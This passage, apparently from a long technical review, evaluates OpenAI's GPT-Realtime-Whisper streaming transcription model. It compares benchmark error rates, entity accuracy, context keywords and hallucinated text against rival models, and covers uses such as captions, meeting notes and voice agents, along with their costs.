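| AA-WER Streaming, English | 5.1% | – | 3.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Pipecat's voice-agent test, English | 2.3% | – | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Dictation in a quiet room, English, normalised | 7.0% | 5.7% | 9.8% | 6.3% | 11.2% |
| Short clips in ten other language and dialect sets | 14.0% | 14.0% | 15.7% | 11.8% | 17.1% |
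| English with a distant microphone and a television | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.4% | 24.8% | 50.4% |
| Conversations in nine languages | 27.3% | 33.8% | 37.2% | 13.7% | – |
| Meetings in English and Chinese, average of four sets | 42.3% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 28.1% | – |

ElevenLabs' model was more accurate than GPT-Realtime-Whisper in Artificial Analysis's benchmark but less accurate in Pipecat's. One reason is that Pipecat's test counts only errors that would change how an AI assistant responds. Daily, which launched the test, gives the example of a caller who asks to "renew" a prescription. Transcribing the word as "review" counts as an error because the assistant would do the wrong thing, whereas writing "gonna" for "going to" doesn't count. A language model, Claude, makes these judgements for 1,000 short English recordings.

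Pipecat re-scored all the services in September 2026, and Lange quotes the results as they stood on 18 November. GPT-Realtime-Whisper made fewer important errors (2.3%) than gpt-4o-transcribe (3.0%), which OpenAI had recommended for higher accuracy. The 0.7-point difference is larger than the roughly 0.25 points below which, according to Pipecat, differences between the most accurate services could be due to chance. Lange quotes only seven rows and writes for AssemblyAI, whose model leads them, so they don't establish GPT-Realtime-Whisper's overall rank.

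Settings explain part of the difference in the dictation test. By default, ElevenLabs' model keeps fillers, repeated words and false starts. When Mansoor and colleagues turned on the option that removes them, the model's error rate fell from 9.8% to 4.3%, below GPT-Realtime-Whisper's 7.0%. Keeping every repetition might suit a court reporter but would annoy someone dictating an email.

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live made fewer errors than GPT-Realtime-Whisper in every row where both have a figure. The difference is small enough to be due to chance on quiet dictation, but large on conversations and meetings. However, with several people talking in the background, Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings, while GPT-Realtime-Whisper always returned a response.

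GPT-Realtime-Whisper did particularly well on recordings that switched between languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined pairs of clips in different languages and counted how often a system lost a language, meaning it got less than 20% of the words in that part. GPT-Realtime-Whisper lost a language in 11% of the recordings. ElevenLabs' model lost one in 62% of the recordings that included English and 93% of the others, although it did far better when the researchers made it finalise text at each pause. The recordings switched speakers as well as languages, so they are only a rough guide to how the model would handle one bilingual person.

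### Whether the successor is more accurate

The independent tests only partly support OpenAI's claim that GPT-Live-Transcribe is more accurate than GPT-Realtime-Whisper. It did much better with a television in the background and somewhat better on quiet dictation. But when Mansoor and colleagues compared the dictation transcripts with the words the reader actually said, both models had an error rate of 5.0%. The two models also had the same average error rate across the ten other language and dialect sets.

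Tu and colleagues found GPT-Realtime-Whisper more accurate than the newer GPT-Live-Transcribe in eight of the nine languages in their conversation test. Its error rate was 14.9% in Spanish, compared with 23.1% for the newer model, and 38.9% in Portuguese, compared with 53.5%. Tu and colleagues were promoting a competing model, but that gave them no obvious reason to favour one OpenAI model over the other.

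A difference in delay settings might explain some of this disagreement. Tu and colleagues do not report which levels they used. They sent audio to every service in 2.9-second chunks, to match their own model. Mansoor and colleagues ran GPT-Live-Transcribe at both low and minimal, and found that the lower setting made it much less accurate:

| Speech | Error rate at low | Error rate at minimal |
|---|---|---|
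| Quiet English dictation | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Whispered English dictation | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| French | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Hindi | 14.0% | 20.6% |

The minimal level was less accurate than low but did not produce the final transcript any faster. The median wait was 0.75 seconds at minimal and 0.74 at low. Mansoor and colleagues did not vary the level for GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

Switching from GPT-Realtime-Whisper to the new model may not improve transcripts, especially for conversations in languages other than English. OpenAI's migration guide recommends running the same recordings through the old model, the new model with no added context, and the new model with its context options. Comparing all three shows whether an improvement comes from the model or from the added context.

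### How much accuracy streaming costs

Artificial Analysis uses the same eight hours of audio for its batch benchmark, where GPT-Transcribe had a word error rate of 3.31%, according to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs*. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's rate was 5.1%, so it made about 50% more errors.

That difference probably overstates how much streaming reduces accuracy, because GPT-Transcribe is also a newer model. The gap is only 1.1 points against gpt-4o-transcribe, which was available when GPT-Realtime-Whisper came out and scored about 4.0%. The tests also treat batch and streaming models differently. Batch models normally receive each earnings call whole, while most streaming models receive it in pieces of about 30 seconds. Artificial Analysis also gives models that accept prompts a short instruction to transcribe every word, but GPT-Realtime-Whisper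 does not accept prompts.

GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe are better matched for comparison, since OpenAI released them on the same day and tested them on the same recordings. The live model's error rate was 0.4 points higher on Common Voice and 0.6 points higher on the real-world recordings. The gap between ElevenLabs' models is larger. On Artificial Analysis's audio, the error rate was 2.3% for Scribe v2 in batch mode and 3.6% for Scribe v2 Realtime. The models in each pair may also differ in ways other than how they receive audio.

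The older batch model whisper-1 can still be the better choice for clear English. On Mansoor and colleagues' quiet dictation, it had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 8.2% for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, although some of that advantage may come from leaving out words the reader repeated. GPT-Realtime-Whisper was more accurate on the ten other language and dialect sets, with an error rate of 14.0% compared with 18.8% for whisper-1, and it returned its final text more than a second sooner.

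## Names, numbers and invented words

Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so it can't show which mistakes matter. Suppose a nurse says, "She should take 25 milligrams of hydralazine with her breakfast." Two models each make one error in those ten words:

| Transcript | Error | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| She should take 25 milligrams of hydralazine with breakfast. | "Her" is missing | 10% |
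| She should take 25 milligrams of hydroxyzine with her breakfast. | The drug is wrong | 10% |

The first error is harmless, but the second could give the patient the wrong medicine, because hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. Similarly, one wrong digit in an account number hardly changes the word error rate of a ten-minute call, but it can bring up another customer's account.

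### Entity accuracy and semantic accuracy

Entity accuracy is the share of names, codes, amounts and similar items that a transcript gets completely right. The nurse's sentence has two entities, the dose and the drug, so the first transcript scores 100% and the second 50%. Long codes are difficult because one wrong character makes the whole code count as wrong. If a model gets each character right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a six-character booking reference right about 89% of the time (0.98⁶).

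Semantic accuracy measures whether the transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. If the nurse says "shouldn't" and the transcript has "should", both entities are correct but the instruction is reversed. Measuring semantic accuracy requires judging the meaning, and researchers often use a language model for this.

The result depends on which qualities the judge scores. In *From Transcription to Reformulation*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two language models score transcripts of Chinese meetings for fidelity, fluency and readability. One speech recogniser's transcripts had a character error rate (the Chinese equivalent of word error rate) of 3.5% and an average score of 4.16 out of 5. After another language model tidied them, the error rate rose to 16.3%, but the score improved to 4.54. The whole gain came from fluency and readability, since both judges scored the tidied text slightly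 lower for fidelity.

The company Besimple AI designed VoiceCodeBench to measure entity accuracy in English workplace speech. The benchmark's 300 recordings contain 1,482 entities, about five in each. Vals AI ran it on a range of models and reports the share of words correct, the share of entities correct, and the share of recordings in which every entity was correct:

| Model | Words | Entities | Recordings with every entity correct |
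|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-transcribe | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 94.9% | 86.8% | 55.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 94.5% | 77.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 94.1% | 91.4% | 67.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 90.5% | 88.0% | 59.3% |

AssemblyAI's model and GPT-Live-Transcribe got almost the same share of words right, but GPT-Live-Transcribe got every entity right in more than twice as many recordings. In a separate test of 19 systems, the VoiceCodeBench paper found a rank correlation of −0.28 between word error rate and entity accuracy. A value of −1 would mean that systems with fewer word errors always got more entities right, and 0 would mean no relationship.

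On average, the models in Vals AI's test recovered 98% to 99% of dates, plain numbers and percentages, but only 62% of email addresses, 57% of postal addresses and 46% of web addresses, where every dot and hyphen must be right. In one recording, an OpenAI model transcribed the serial number SN-K8R-2001 as SN-KHR-2001, probably because "eight" sounds like the letter H.

Vals AI did not test GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The closest evidence is the model's good result in Pipecat's voice-agent test, but that doesn't show how well it transcribes serial numbers or email addresses.

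### Giving the model context

A model can use information about a recording to choose between words that sound alike. Suppose the caterer says, "Two trays for Katz." The surname sounds the same as "cats", which is a much more common word. The choice between them roughly follows this rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(word | sound, context) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor is how well the sound fits the word, and here it is equal for both. The second is how likely the word is in this context. If "cats" is normally 20 times as likely, the transcript will say "cats". If the application supplies "Katz" as a keyword, and this makes the name 100 times as likely as before, "Katz" wins by five to one. (These numbers are invented, and current models learn the combined effect in training instead of calculating each factor separately.)

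OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe accept three kinds of context, which OpenAI describes in its current guide. The examples here are for the caterer:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | The topic or setting | A caterer dictating orders to suppliers |
| keywords | Exact terms that may come up | Katz, spelt, Premium Plus |
| languages | Languages the speakers may use | English and Spanish |

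In generally available sessions, GPT-Realtime-Whisper accepts only one of these aids, a hint naming a single language. An application that needs the spelling "Katz" would have to correct the text afterwards, perhaps by comparing it with the caterer's customer list. OpenAI's older models fall in between. According to OpenAI's API reference, whisper-1 treats its prompt as a list of keywords, while gpt-4o-transcribe takes a free-text description.

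How much context helps depends on the kind. Wang and colleagues tested three models on Chinese sentences containing easily confused names. The third, UniGSR, is their own:

| Context supplied | FunASR | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | UniGSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.35% | 8.73% | 8.52% |
| Keywords | 4.30% | 7.97% | 4.79% |
| Subject area | 6.20% | 8.86% | 9.65% |
| Earlier dialogue | 3.76% | 6.31% | 6.01% |
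| Profile of the user | 6.18% | 8.85% | 17.00% |

Keywords and earlier dialogue lowered the character error rate in all three models. Naming the subject area did little for two of them and made the third worse. *HearInContext* (Gao, Tian and Suo, 2026) found a similar pattern with Mandarin and English homophones, where models recovered more of the right words when the context named them than when it only implied them.

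Transcribing names more accurately may not noticeably change word error rate, since names are a small share of most speech. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports that adding context to the prompt did not detectably change word error rate in a preregistered test on oral-history recordings.

When OpenAI released GPT-Live-Transcribe, it reported that the model's semantic accuracy on a test named Context Aware Automatic Speech Recognition rose from 38.5% to 44.6% with a free-form description of the context. Even with the description, the model failed on more than half of the test.

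OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it built or scored the benchmark, and no public description of it seems to exist. It is unclear which languages the recordings are in, whether the speech is real or synthetic, and whether a person or a language model judges the answers. The low scores suggest that OpenAI picked cases that are hard to resolve from sound alone, so 44.6% is a poor guide to performance on ordinary speech. OpenAI also gave no figures for keywords or for GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

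### Hinted words that nobody said

Supplying "Katz" as a keyword can help the model transcribe "Two trays for Katz," but it makes "Katz" more likely everywhere, so the model may also write it when the caterer says, "Keep the cats out of the kitchen." OpenAI says keywords are hints and should appear in the transcript only when the audio contains them, but it also tells developers to check for keywords that were not spoken.

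*Contextual Earnings-22* (2026), a benchmark based on company earnings calls, measures keyword accuracy with precision and recall. Recall is the share of spoken keywords that the transcript gets right, and precision is the share of keywords in the transcript that the speaker said at that point. Suppose a caller says five keywords and the transcript contains six, four of them correct. Recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Both measures are needed because recall doesn't count the two false keywords.

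The hardest check is to supply a list in which every word is wrong. *Think Before You Transcribe* (2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs the same recording with correct terms, terms retrieved by software, and entirely incorrect terms, so any difference in the transcript comes from the list. Context can also mislead a model without containing a wrong word. In Wang and colleagues' test, adding a user profile doubled UniGSR's error rate from 8.5% to 17.0%.

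Text from the prompt sometimes ends up in the transcript. According to the title of a November 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gpt-4o-transcribe returned text from its prompt when the audio was very short or silent. In a February 2026 thread, a user reported "prompt leakage" from the mini version. GPT-Realtime-Whisper avoids this problem because applications cannot give it a prompt or keyword list.

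### Why models invent text

A hallucination is text in a transcript that nobody said. Unlike an ordinary mishearing, such as "flower" for "flour", it doesn't resemble anything in the audio.

The rule for "Katz" and "cats" also helps explain hallucination. In silence or steady noise, no word fits the sound much better than any other, so the choice depends mostly on which words are likely as text. A well-trained model should return nothing, but if its training data included videos with subtitles over music or silence, it may have learned to associate those sounds with phrases like "Thanks for watching". Each invented word then becomes context for the next, so the decoder can produce a fluent sentence.

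Researchers have looked for where in a model the transcript stops following the audio. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that skipping the final encoder block in two speech recognisers changed the output for nearly every recording, while skipping a middle block had little effect. The paper presents this as a precondition for hallucination, not a complete explanation. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces invented text in recognisers built on large language models to self-attention layers that gave too much weight to text and too little to sound.

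### The original Whisper in 2023

The best-known figures concern the original Whisper. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues sent 13,140 short recordings to OpenAI's Whisper API in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice, used a program to find extra text that differed between the two runs, and checked the results by hand.

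Researchers found invented text in at least one of two Whisper runs for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed inventions that were identical in both runs.

The 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful. Of the 312 transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained phrases that suggested a false source, such as a broadcaster or website. Some transcripts fell into more than one category. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper invented a medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics", when transcribing another recording.

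Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, and Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper was more likely to invent text when a larger share of the recording was non-speech. Word error rate would barely reflect this problem, since a few invented sentences make little difference to an average over thousands of recordings.

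OpenAI's service had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations. In the spring, 312 of 374 runs on those recordings had produced them, so the drop is too large to be chance. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable hallucinations when they sent the same recordings to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. That comparison is unfair to Whisper, though, because the researchers had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures, and the other systems could have failed on different ones.

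Later work on the open-source versions used audio without speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper tended to produce the same phrases again and again. They listed these phrases and deleted them from transcripts, which lowered the word error rate. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of the inputs in the 2025 study.

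### Newer models

Newer models still hallucinate, but the published rates vary enormously with the audio. Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 520 clips of noise, silence, music or speech too faint to understand, and counted any text output as a hallucination. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, used real speech from earnings calls. They chose the clips on which seven open models, including four versions of Whisper, disagreed most, and paid people to mark every invented phrase. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) compares parliamentary speeches with noisier telephone conversations. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) covers standard test recordings.

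| Source | Audio | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No intelligible speech | 5.4% to 16.0%, depending on the model |
| *HALAS* | Difficult clips from earnings calls | 21.4% to 43.8% |
| *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs* | Telephone conversations | Up to 20% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation* | Standard English tests | 0.007% to 0.014% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation* | Speech that switches languages | 0.26% to 1.78% |

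The *HALAS* figures are high by design, so they are not an estimate of how often a customer would see invented text. They show that hallucination occurs in real speech as well as in silence, and sometimes in an otherwise good transcript. One such transcript had a word error rate of only 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen.

A filter for common phrases would catch many of these invented words, since each model's ten most frequent phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations on average. But it would also delete real speech, because those phrases include "thank you", "okay" and "yes". In a program that takes orders, deleting every "yes" would do more harm than the hallucinations. Automatic detectors are not yet reliable either. The best one in *HALAS* found 58.5% of the transcripts with hallucinations, and 46% of its alarms were false.

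OpenAI has published one relevant comparison, an internal test with background noise and silent intervals, in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). The December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper V2 and 70% fewer than earlier gpt-4o-transcribe models. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so it is unclear how many hallucinations remained.

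Nobody appears to have published a hallucination rate for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The 1.4% figure from 2023 doesn't apply because it describes a different model on unusual recordings, and OpenAI's service had changed a great deal by the end of that year. OpenAI's 90% improvement doesn't apply either, because it is for gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. Mansoor and colleagues found that GPT-Realtime-Whisper mostly left words out when several people were talking in the background. This is mildly reassuring, but the model could still invent words during silence.

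The question matters for this model because OpenAI's servers do not detect speech for it. If an application streams continuously, the model also receives pauses and background noise. Developers can reduce the risk by running voice activity detection themselves and sending only speech.

### Telephone calls, accents and mixed languages

Phone lines remove part of the sound, which makes codes especially hard to recognise. In *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, Brückner (2026) of Parloa, which makes voice agents for businesses, compared OpenAI's voice model GPT-Live-1 with transcription systems from Microsoft and Deepgram on telephone-like audio. In ordinary German speech, GPT-Live-1's word error rate was within about three percentage points of the other two. On German codes that mixed letters and digits, its entity accuracy was 9 to 21 points lower. In English,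 it was competitive on both ordinary speech and codes.

When Parloa repeated parts of the test, overall scores stayed about the same, but around 20% of the items switched between right and wrong. Two runs can therefore both score 90% but fail on different account numbers. The transcription systems were more consistent than GPT-Live-1. Parloa did not test GPT-Realtime-Whisper, so its consistency is unknown, but transcribing each recording several times would measure it.

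There is less evidence on accents. The *HALAS* recordings include speakers from 27 countries, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for each country. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation* separates Chinese dialects from standard Mandarin. The six existing models it covers hallucinated roughly 4 to 28 times as often on dialects as on Mandarin, although the highest rate was only 0.37%. Dialects can also differ in vocabulary and grammar, so these results are only an indirect guide to accents.

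The same models hallucinated most often when speakers switched languages. GPT-Realtime-Whisper handled switching better than some rivals in Mansoor and colleagues' test, but it accepts only one language as a hint. For bilingual callers, developers have to either name one language or leave the hint out, and should test both options.

### The tests OpenAI recommends

OpenAI advises developers to track the errors that matter to their own application and not to rely on word error rate alone. OpenAI's launch guide for GPT-Realtime-Whisper asks for test recordings with numbers, dates, currency, email addresses, product names and specialist terms, in every language the product will support. OpenAI's migration guide adds more specific checks:

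| What to test | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Names, medicines, account identifiers, numbers and email addresses | Exact matches |
| Accents, background noise, phone audio and short phrases | Errors under each condition |
| Speakers who switch or mix languages | Accuracy during the switch |
| Keywords, in models that accept them | Hinted words that nobody said |
| Final transcripts | Missing text |
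| Partial transcripts | How often the text changes before it is final |
| Empty audio and interrupted sessions | Whether the application handles them correctly |

The keyword check doesn't apply to GPT-Realtime-Whisper, and the empty-audio check deserves more time than its place near the end of OpenAI's list suggests. The caterer's developer could leave the tablet recording in the kitchen for an hour with the fans on and nobody speaking. The correct transcript would be blank, so any words the model produced would be hallucinations.

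## Uses and cost

OpenAI suggests GPT-Realtime-Whisper for captions, meeting notes, voice agents and follow-up after calls. Microsoft also suggests it for call review and transcripts that accompany a live translation. Some of these uses need text while a person is still talking, but a cheaper model can handle those that need it only soon afterwards.

Neither OpenAI nor any customer appears to have named a product that runs on GPT-Realtime-Whisper. OpenAI mentions Zillow, Priceline, Deutsche Telekom and Vimeo in its launch announcement, but in connection with voice assistants and translation.

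### Live captions

Live captions have to keep pace with the speaker so that deaf people can follow a lecture as it happens. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for accessible websites, require captions on live video at Level AA but set no limit on delay or errors. Level AA is the level that accessibility laws usually cite.

Television regulators have been more specific. In the 2010s Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, advised broadcasters to keep live subtitles within three seconds of the speech. It also had them measure accuracy with the NER model, a scoring method whose usual pass mark is 98%:

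NER accuracy = (*N* − *E* − *R*) ÷ *N* × 100

Here *N* is the number of words in the captions, *E* covers editing errors, such as information left out, and *R* covers recognition errors. A serious error counts as 1, a standard one as 0.5 and a minor one as 0.25.

Three seconds should be within reach, judging by the median of about 1.2 seconds, before network time, for Mistral's comparable model.

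Accuracy is harder to judge because testers have published word error rates for the model, not NER scores. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's 5.1% error rate in the June benchmark converts roughly to an NER score of 98.7% if every error was minor and about 97.5% if every error was standard, so the score could be above or below the pass mark. In meetings where each person wore a headset, the model's error rate was 29.6%, which would put the score below 93% even if every error was minor. An organiser captioning a panel discussion for deaf guests should therefore be ready to use a human captioner.

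Under WCAG's definition, captions must also identify the speaker where that isn't obvious and include any non-speech sounds that viewers need to follow the content. OpenAI documents no labels for speakers or for sounds such as applause in this model's output, so the application or a person has to add them.

### Notes during a meeting

Meeting notes can tolerate a longer delay than captions, since a summary is still useful a few seconds late. They also tolerate small errors, because a language model that summarises "we agreed order the flour Friday" will probably restore the missing "to". But it can't correct a wrong name or date, and those are often the most important part of an action item.

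For live meeting notes, the microphone matters more than the delay setting. Online meetings have an advantage because the software can usually keep each participant's audio separate, which also lets the application identify who spoke. In a conference room with one microphone on the table, live notes are likely to contain many mistakes because GPT-Realtime-Whisper performed badly with a distant microphone.

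Many organisations don't need to build their own tool for meeting notes. In September 2026 OpenAI released a Meetings plugin for ChatGPT, which writes summaries with action items and deletes the audio once the notes are ready, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI doesn't say which transcription model the plugin uses. ChatGPT's record mode can also tell several speakers apart, which GPT-Realtime-Whisper can't.

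### Medical and legal records

A doctor or lawyer may want to see text immediately, to check that the microphone works and correct obvious mistakes. But someone may rely on the filed document months later, when nobody remembers what the speaker said, so there is no reason to accept extra errors in it to save a second.

A second pass over the saved recording can use everything the speaker said later. It can also use a model that accepts keywords, such as GPT-Transcribe, which GPT-Realtime-Whisper does not. For example, a clinic could give GPT-Transcribe the names of the medicines it prescribes. In OpenAI's own test on real-world recordings, GPT-Transcribe made about 23% fewer errors than GPT-Realtime-Whisper, even without a drug list tailored to one clinic.

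If the live draft of the nurse's sentence about hydralazine says "hydroxyzine" and the second transcript says "hydralazine", a program can compare the two, highlight the difference and play those few seconds of audio to the nurse. This check fails when both models make the same mistake, so a person still has to confirm every drug and dose.

A court record also has to preserve repeated words and false starts, and attribute every sentence to the right speaker. OpenAI's speaker-labelling model is due to shut down in February 2027, so a legal team should get speaker labels from another source or record each person on a separate channel.

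### Call review and live translation

Microsoft recommends GPT-Realtime-Whisper for compliance and quality review, but most review takes place after the call. A batch transcript is cheaper and usually more accurate for a manager checking whether staff gave a required warning on yesterday's calls.

Live text is worth having when someone can still act on it, for example when a supervisor joins a call because a customer has threatened to leave. Even then, the supervisor may need the text only at the end of each turn. GPT-Transcribe can provide this in a live session if the application commits the audio whenever someone stops speaking. It automatically uses earlier transcribed turns as context, which should help with recurring names. Word-by-word text is necessary only if callers speak at length without pausing or the supervisor must be alerted before they finish.

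In live translation, the transcript lets listeners who know the speaker's language follow the original words, and gives the organiser something to check the translation against. GPT-Realtime-Translate and GPT-Realtime-Whisper process the sound separately, so they can disagree. If a caterer says "flour" in a talk, GPT-Realtime-Whisper might transcribe it as "flower" while GPT-Realtime-Translate correctly translates it into German as "Mehl". A difference like this shows an editor where to listen again, but doesn't show which model was right.

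Running both models costs $0.051 a minute, or $3.06 an hour. If the event needs three target languages and each requires its own translation session, the total is $0.119 a minute, or $7.14 an hour. The transcript accounts for only $1.02 of the hourly total because one is enough for all three translations.

### Two kinds of voice agent

In a chained voice agent, a speech-to-text model transcribes the caller, a text model decides what to do, and a text-to-speech model speaks the answer. The text model never receives the audio, so the agent will act on a transcription error unless something in the text reveals it. If the transcript says "Send fifty bags of flower to the bakery", the text model can probably infer that the caller meant flour. But if the caller said "fifteen", nothing in the sentence reveals that mistake.

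In a speech-to-speech agent, a single model, such as GPT-Realtime-2, takes in the sound and produces the spoken answer. Any transcript of the caller comes from a separate model, such as GPT-Realtime-Whisper, and serves only as a record. The agent could order fifteen bags correctly while the transcript shows fifty. A manager who later checks the order against the transcript would blame the agent for a mistake it hadn't made.

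The chained design is still useful because developers can inspect the text between stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents* suggests it for applications that need to store the transcript, run policy checks before the text model responds, or hold back speech until the workflow reaches an approved answer. A bank might accept slower replies for that control. The chained design also lets developers replace the transcription model without changing the rest, which is useful when a newer model handles local accents better.

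### When the transcript and the agent disagree

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a notebook of explanations and working code, gives an example from an insurance call in which the voice model responds correctly despite an error in the transcript. The transcript reads "I had otoo accident", but the model replies, "Got it, you had an auto accident."

An insurer's claims program that searches transcripts for "auto accident" would miss this call. OpenAI says accuracy is particularly important when a transcript triggers an action in other software, when another program summarises it or uses it as input, and when the user can see it.

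The notebook solves this by having the voice model produce the transcript too. After the caller finishes a turn, the application sends a second request over the same connection, with instructions to write down exactly what the caller said. The request sets "conversation" to "none", which keeps the transcript out of the conversation so it can't affect later replies. OpenAI calls this out-of-band transcription.

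The voice model can use the rest of the conversation to resolve unclear words. For instance, if a caller has spelled out a surname once, the model can spell it correctly in later turns. The instructions also require the model to preserve hesitations and mistakes, and to leave a policy number unchanged even if it doesn't match the usual format. Otherwise, the model could alter the number to fit the format and produce one that belongs to another customer.

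In OpenAI's examples, out-of-band transcription cost 3 to 5 times as much as gpt-4o-transcribe when each request included only the latest turn. With the full conversation, it cost 16 to 22 times as much because each request resends all the earlier turns. GPT-Realtime-Whisper did not exist when OpenAI wrote the notebook, so the comparison doesn't show whether it or out-of-band transcription would produce better transcripts. Anyone who copies the code also has to replace the voice model, gpt-realtime, which shuts down on 20 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends gpt-realtime-2.1.

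Using one model to both respond to the caller and transcribe the call reduces disagreement between the response and the transcript, but both can be wrong. If the model mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", it may also write "fifty" in the transcript, which will then appear to confirm the wrong order. The transcript can still differ from what the model acted on, because a second request generates it separately. For auditing an agent, a transcript from an independent model may be more useful, since a person can check the calls where the two models disagree.

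### What GPT-Live-1 changes

GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released in the API on 10 September 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues that each handoff in a chained agent adds delay and can lose the timing or context of the conversation. One customer that makes voice agents for patients reported removing 23,000 lines of code after replacing its chained system.

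GPT-Live-1 also supplies its own transcripts and accepts keywords, so many voice agents no longer need a separate transcription model. OpenAI does not explain how the model produces those transcripts, and it is unclear how often they differ from the model's interpretation of the speech.

Errors can still pass from one model to another. GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation but delegates harder reasoning and actions to a second model, the backend. If GPT-Live-1 passes on "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the backend works from the wrong number, as the text model in a chained agent would. In Parloa's test, GPT-Live-1 was also weaker than dedicated transcription systems on German codes, so a German insurer might still want a separate transcript of policy numbers.

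GPT-Live-1 is not a replacement for GPT-Realtime-Whisper for captions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model does not support transcription sessions and costs $0.05 a minute, with the backend charged separately. Adding GPT-Realtime-Whisper to a GPT-Live-1 agent for a second record of the caller's speech raises that price by 34%, to $0.067 a minute.

### What transcription costs

GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs $0.017 a minute, which is $1.02 an hour or $17 per 1,000 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) found prices from $2 to $17 per 1,000 minutes among streaming models, which puts GPT-Realtime-Whisper at the top of the range. OpenAI charges the same for its successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe. GPT-Transcribe costs $0.0045 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe*.

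A call centre with 10,000 hours of calls a month has 600,000 minutes to transcribe. The prices of the three rivals are from June 2026:

| Model | Per minute | Per hour | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | $0.017 | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | $0.017 | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | $0.0065 | $0.39 | $3,900 |
| GPT-Transcribe | $0.0045 | $0.27 | $2,700 |
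| Cartesia Ink-2, with an external detector for the end of speech | $0.004 | $0.24 | $2,400 |
| Soniox Realtime | $0.002 | $0.12 | $1,200 |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper live, then GPT-Transcribe on the recording | $0.0215 | $1.29 | $12,900 |

If the call centre only reviews calls afterwards, GPT-Transcribe saves it $7,500 a month. If it needs live text but wants a more accurate record of the calls that lead to complaints, it can run the second pass on only those calls. Doing this for one call in ten adds $270 a month.

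These totals assume one audio stream per call. With a separate session for each side, the GPT-Realtime-Whisper bill would double to $20,400. OpenAI lists the price by audio duration, so sending only the parts where someone is speaking should remove most of the increase. The first invoice from a small trial would confirm this.

For clear English, ElevenLabs' and Cartesia's models look like better choices than GPT-Realtime-Whisper, because both were more accurate in the June benchmark and cost less than half as much. Choosing ElevenLabs would save the call centre $75,600 a year. Soniox's model is the cheapest, but its error rate of 11.9% was more than twice GPT-Realtime-Whisper's.

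GPT-Realtime-Whisper is worth its higher price if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the price difference. If calls average six minutes, it costs 6.3 cents more per call than ElevenLabs' model. If correcting a mistake takes $2 of staff time, GPT-Realtime-Whisper has to prevent about three more mistakes per hundred calls to cover the extra cost.

A helpline whose callers switch between languages could plausibly reach that figure, because ElevenLabs' model often lost a language in Mansoor and colleagues' test. Before paying more, the helpline should try making that model finalise text at each pause, which helped greatly in the same test.

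GPT-Realtime-Whisper is no cheaper than GPT-Live-Transcribe. The best reason to keep the older model would be fewer errors in a test on the customer's own recordings. Tu and colleagues found that it made fewer errors on Spanish and Portuguese conversations.

### ChatGPT's live dictation

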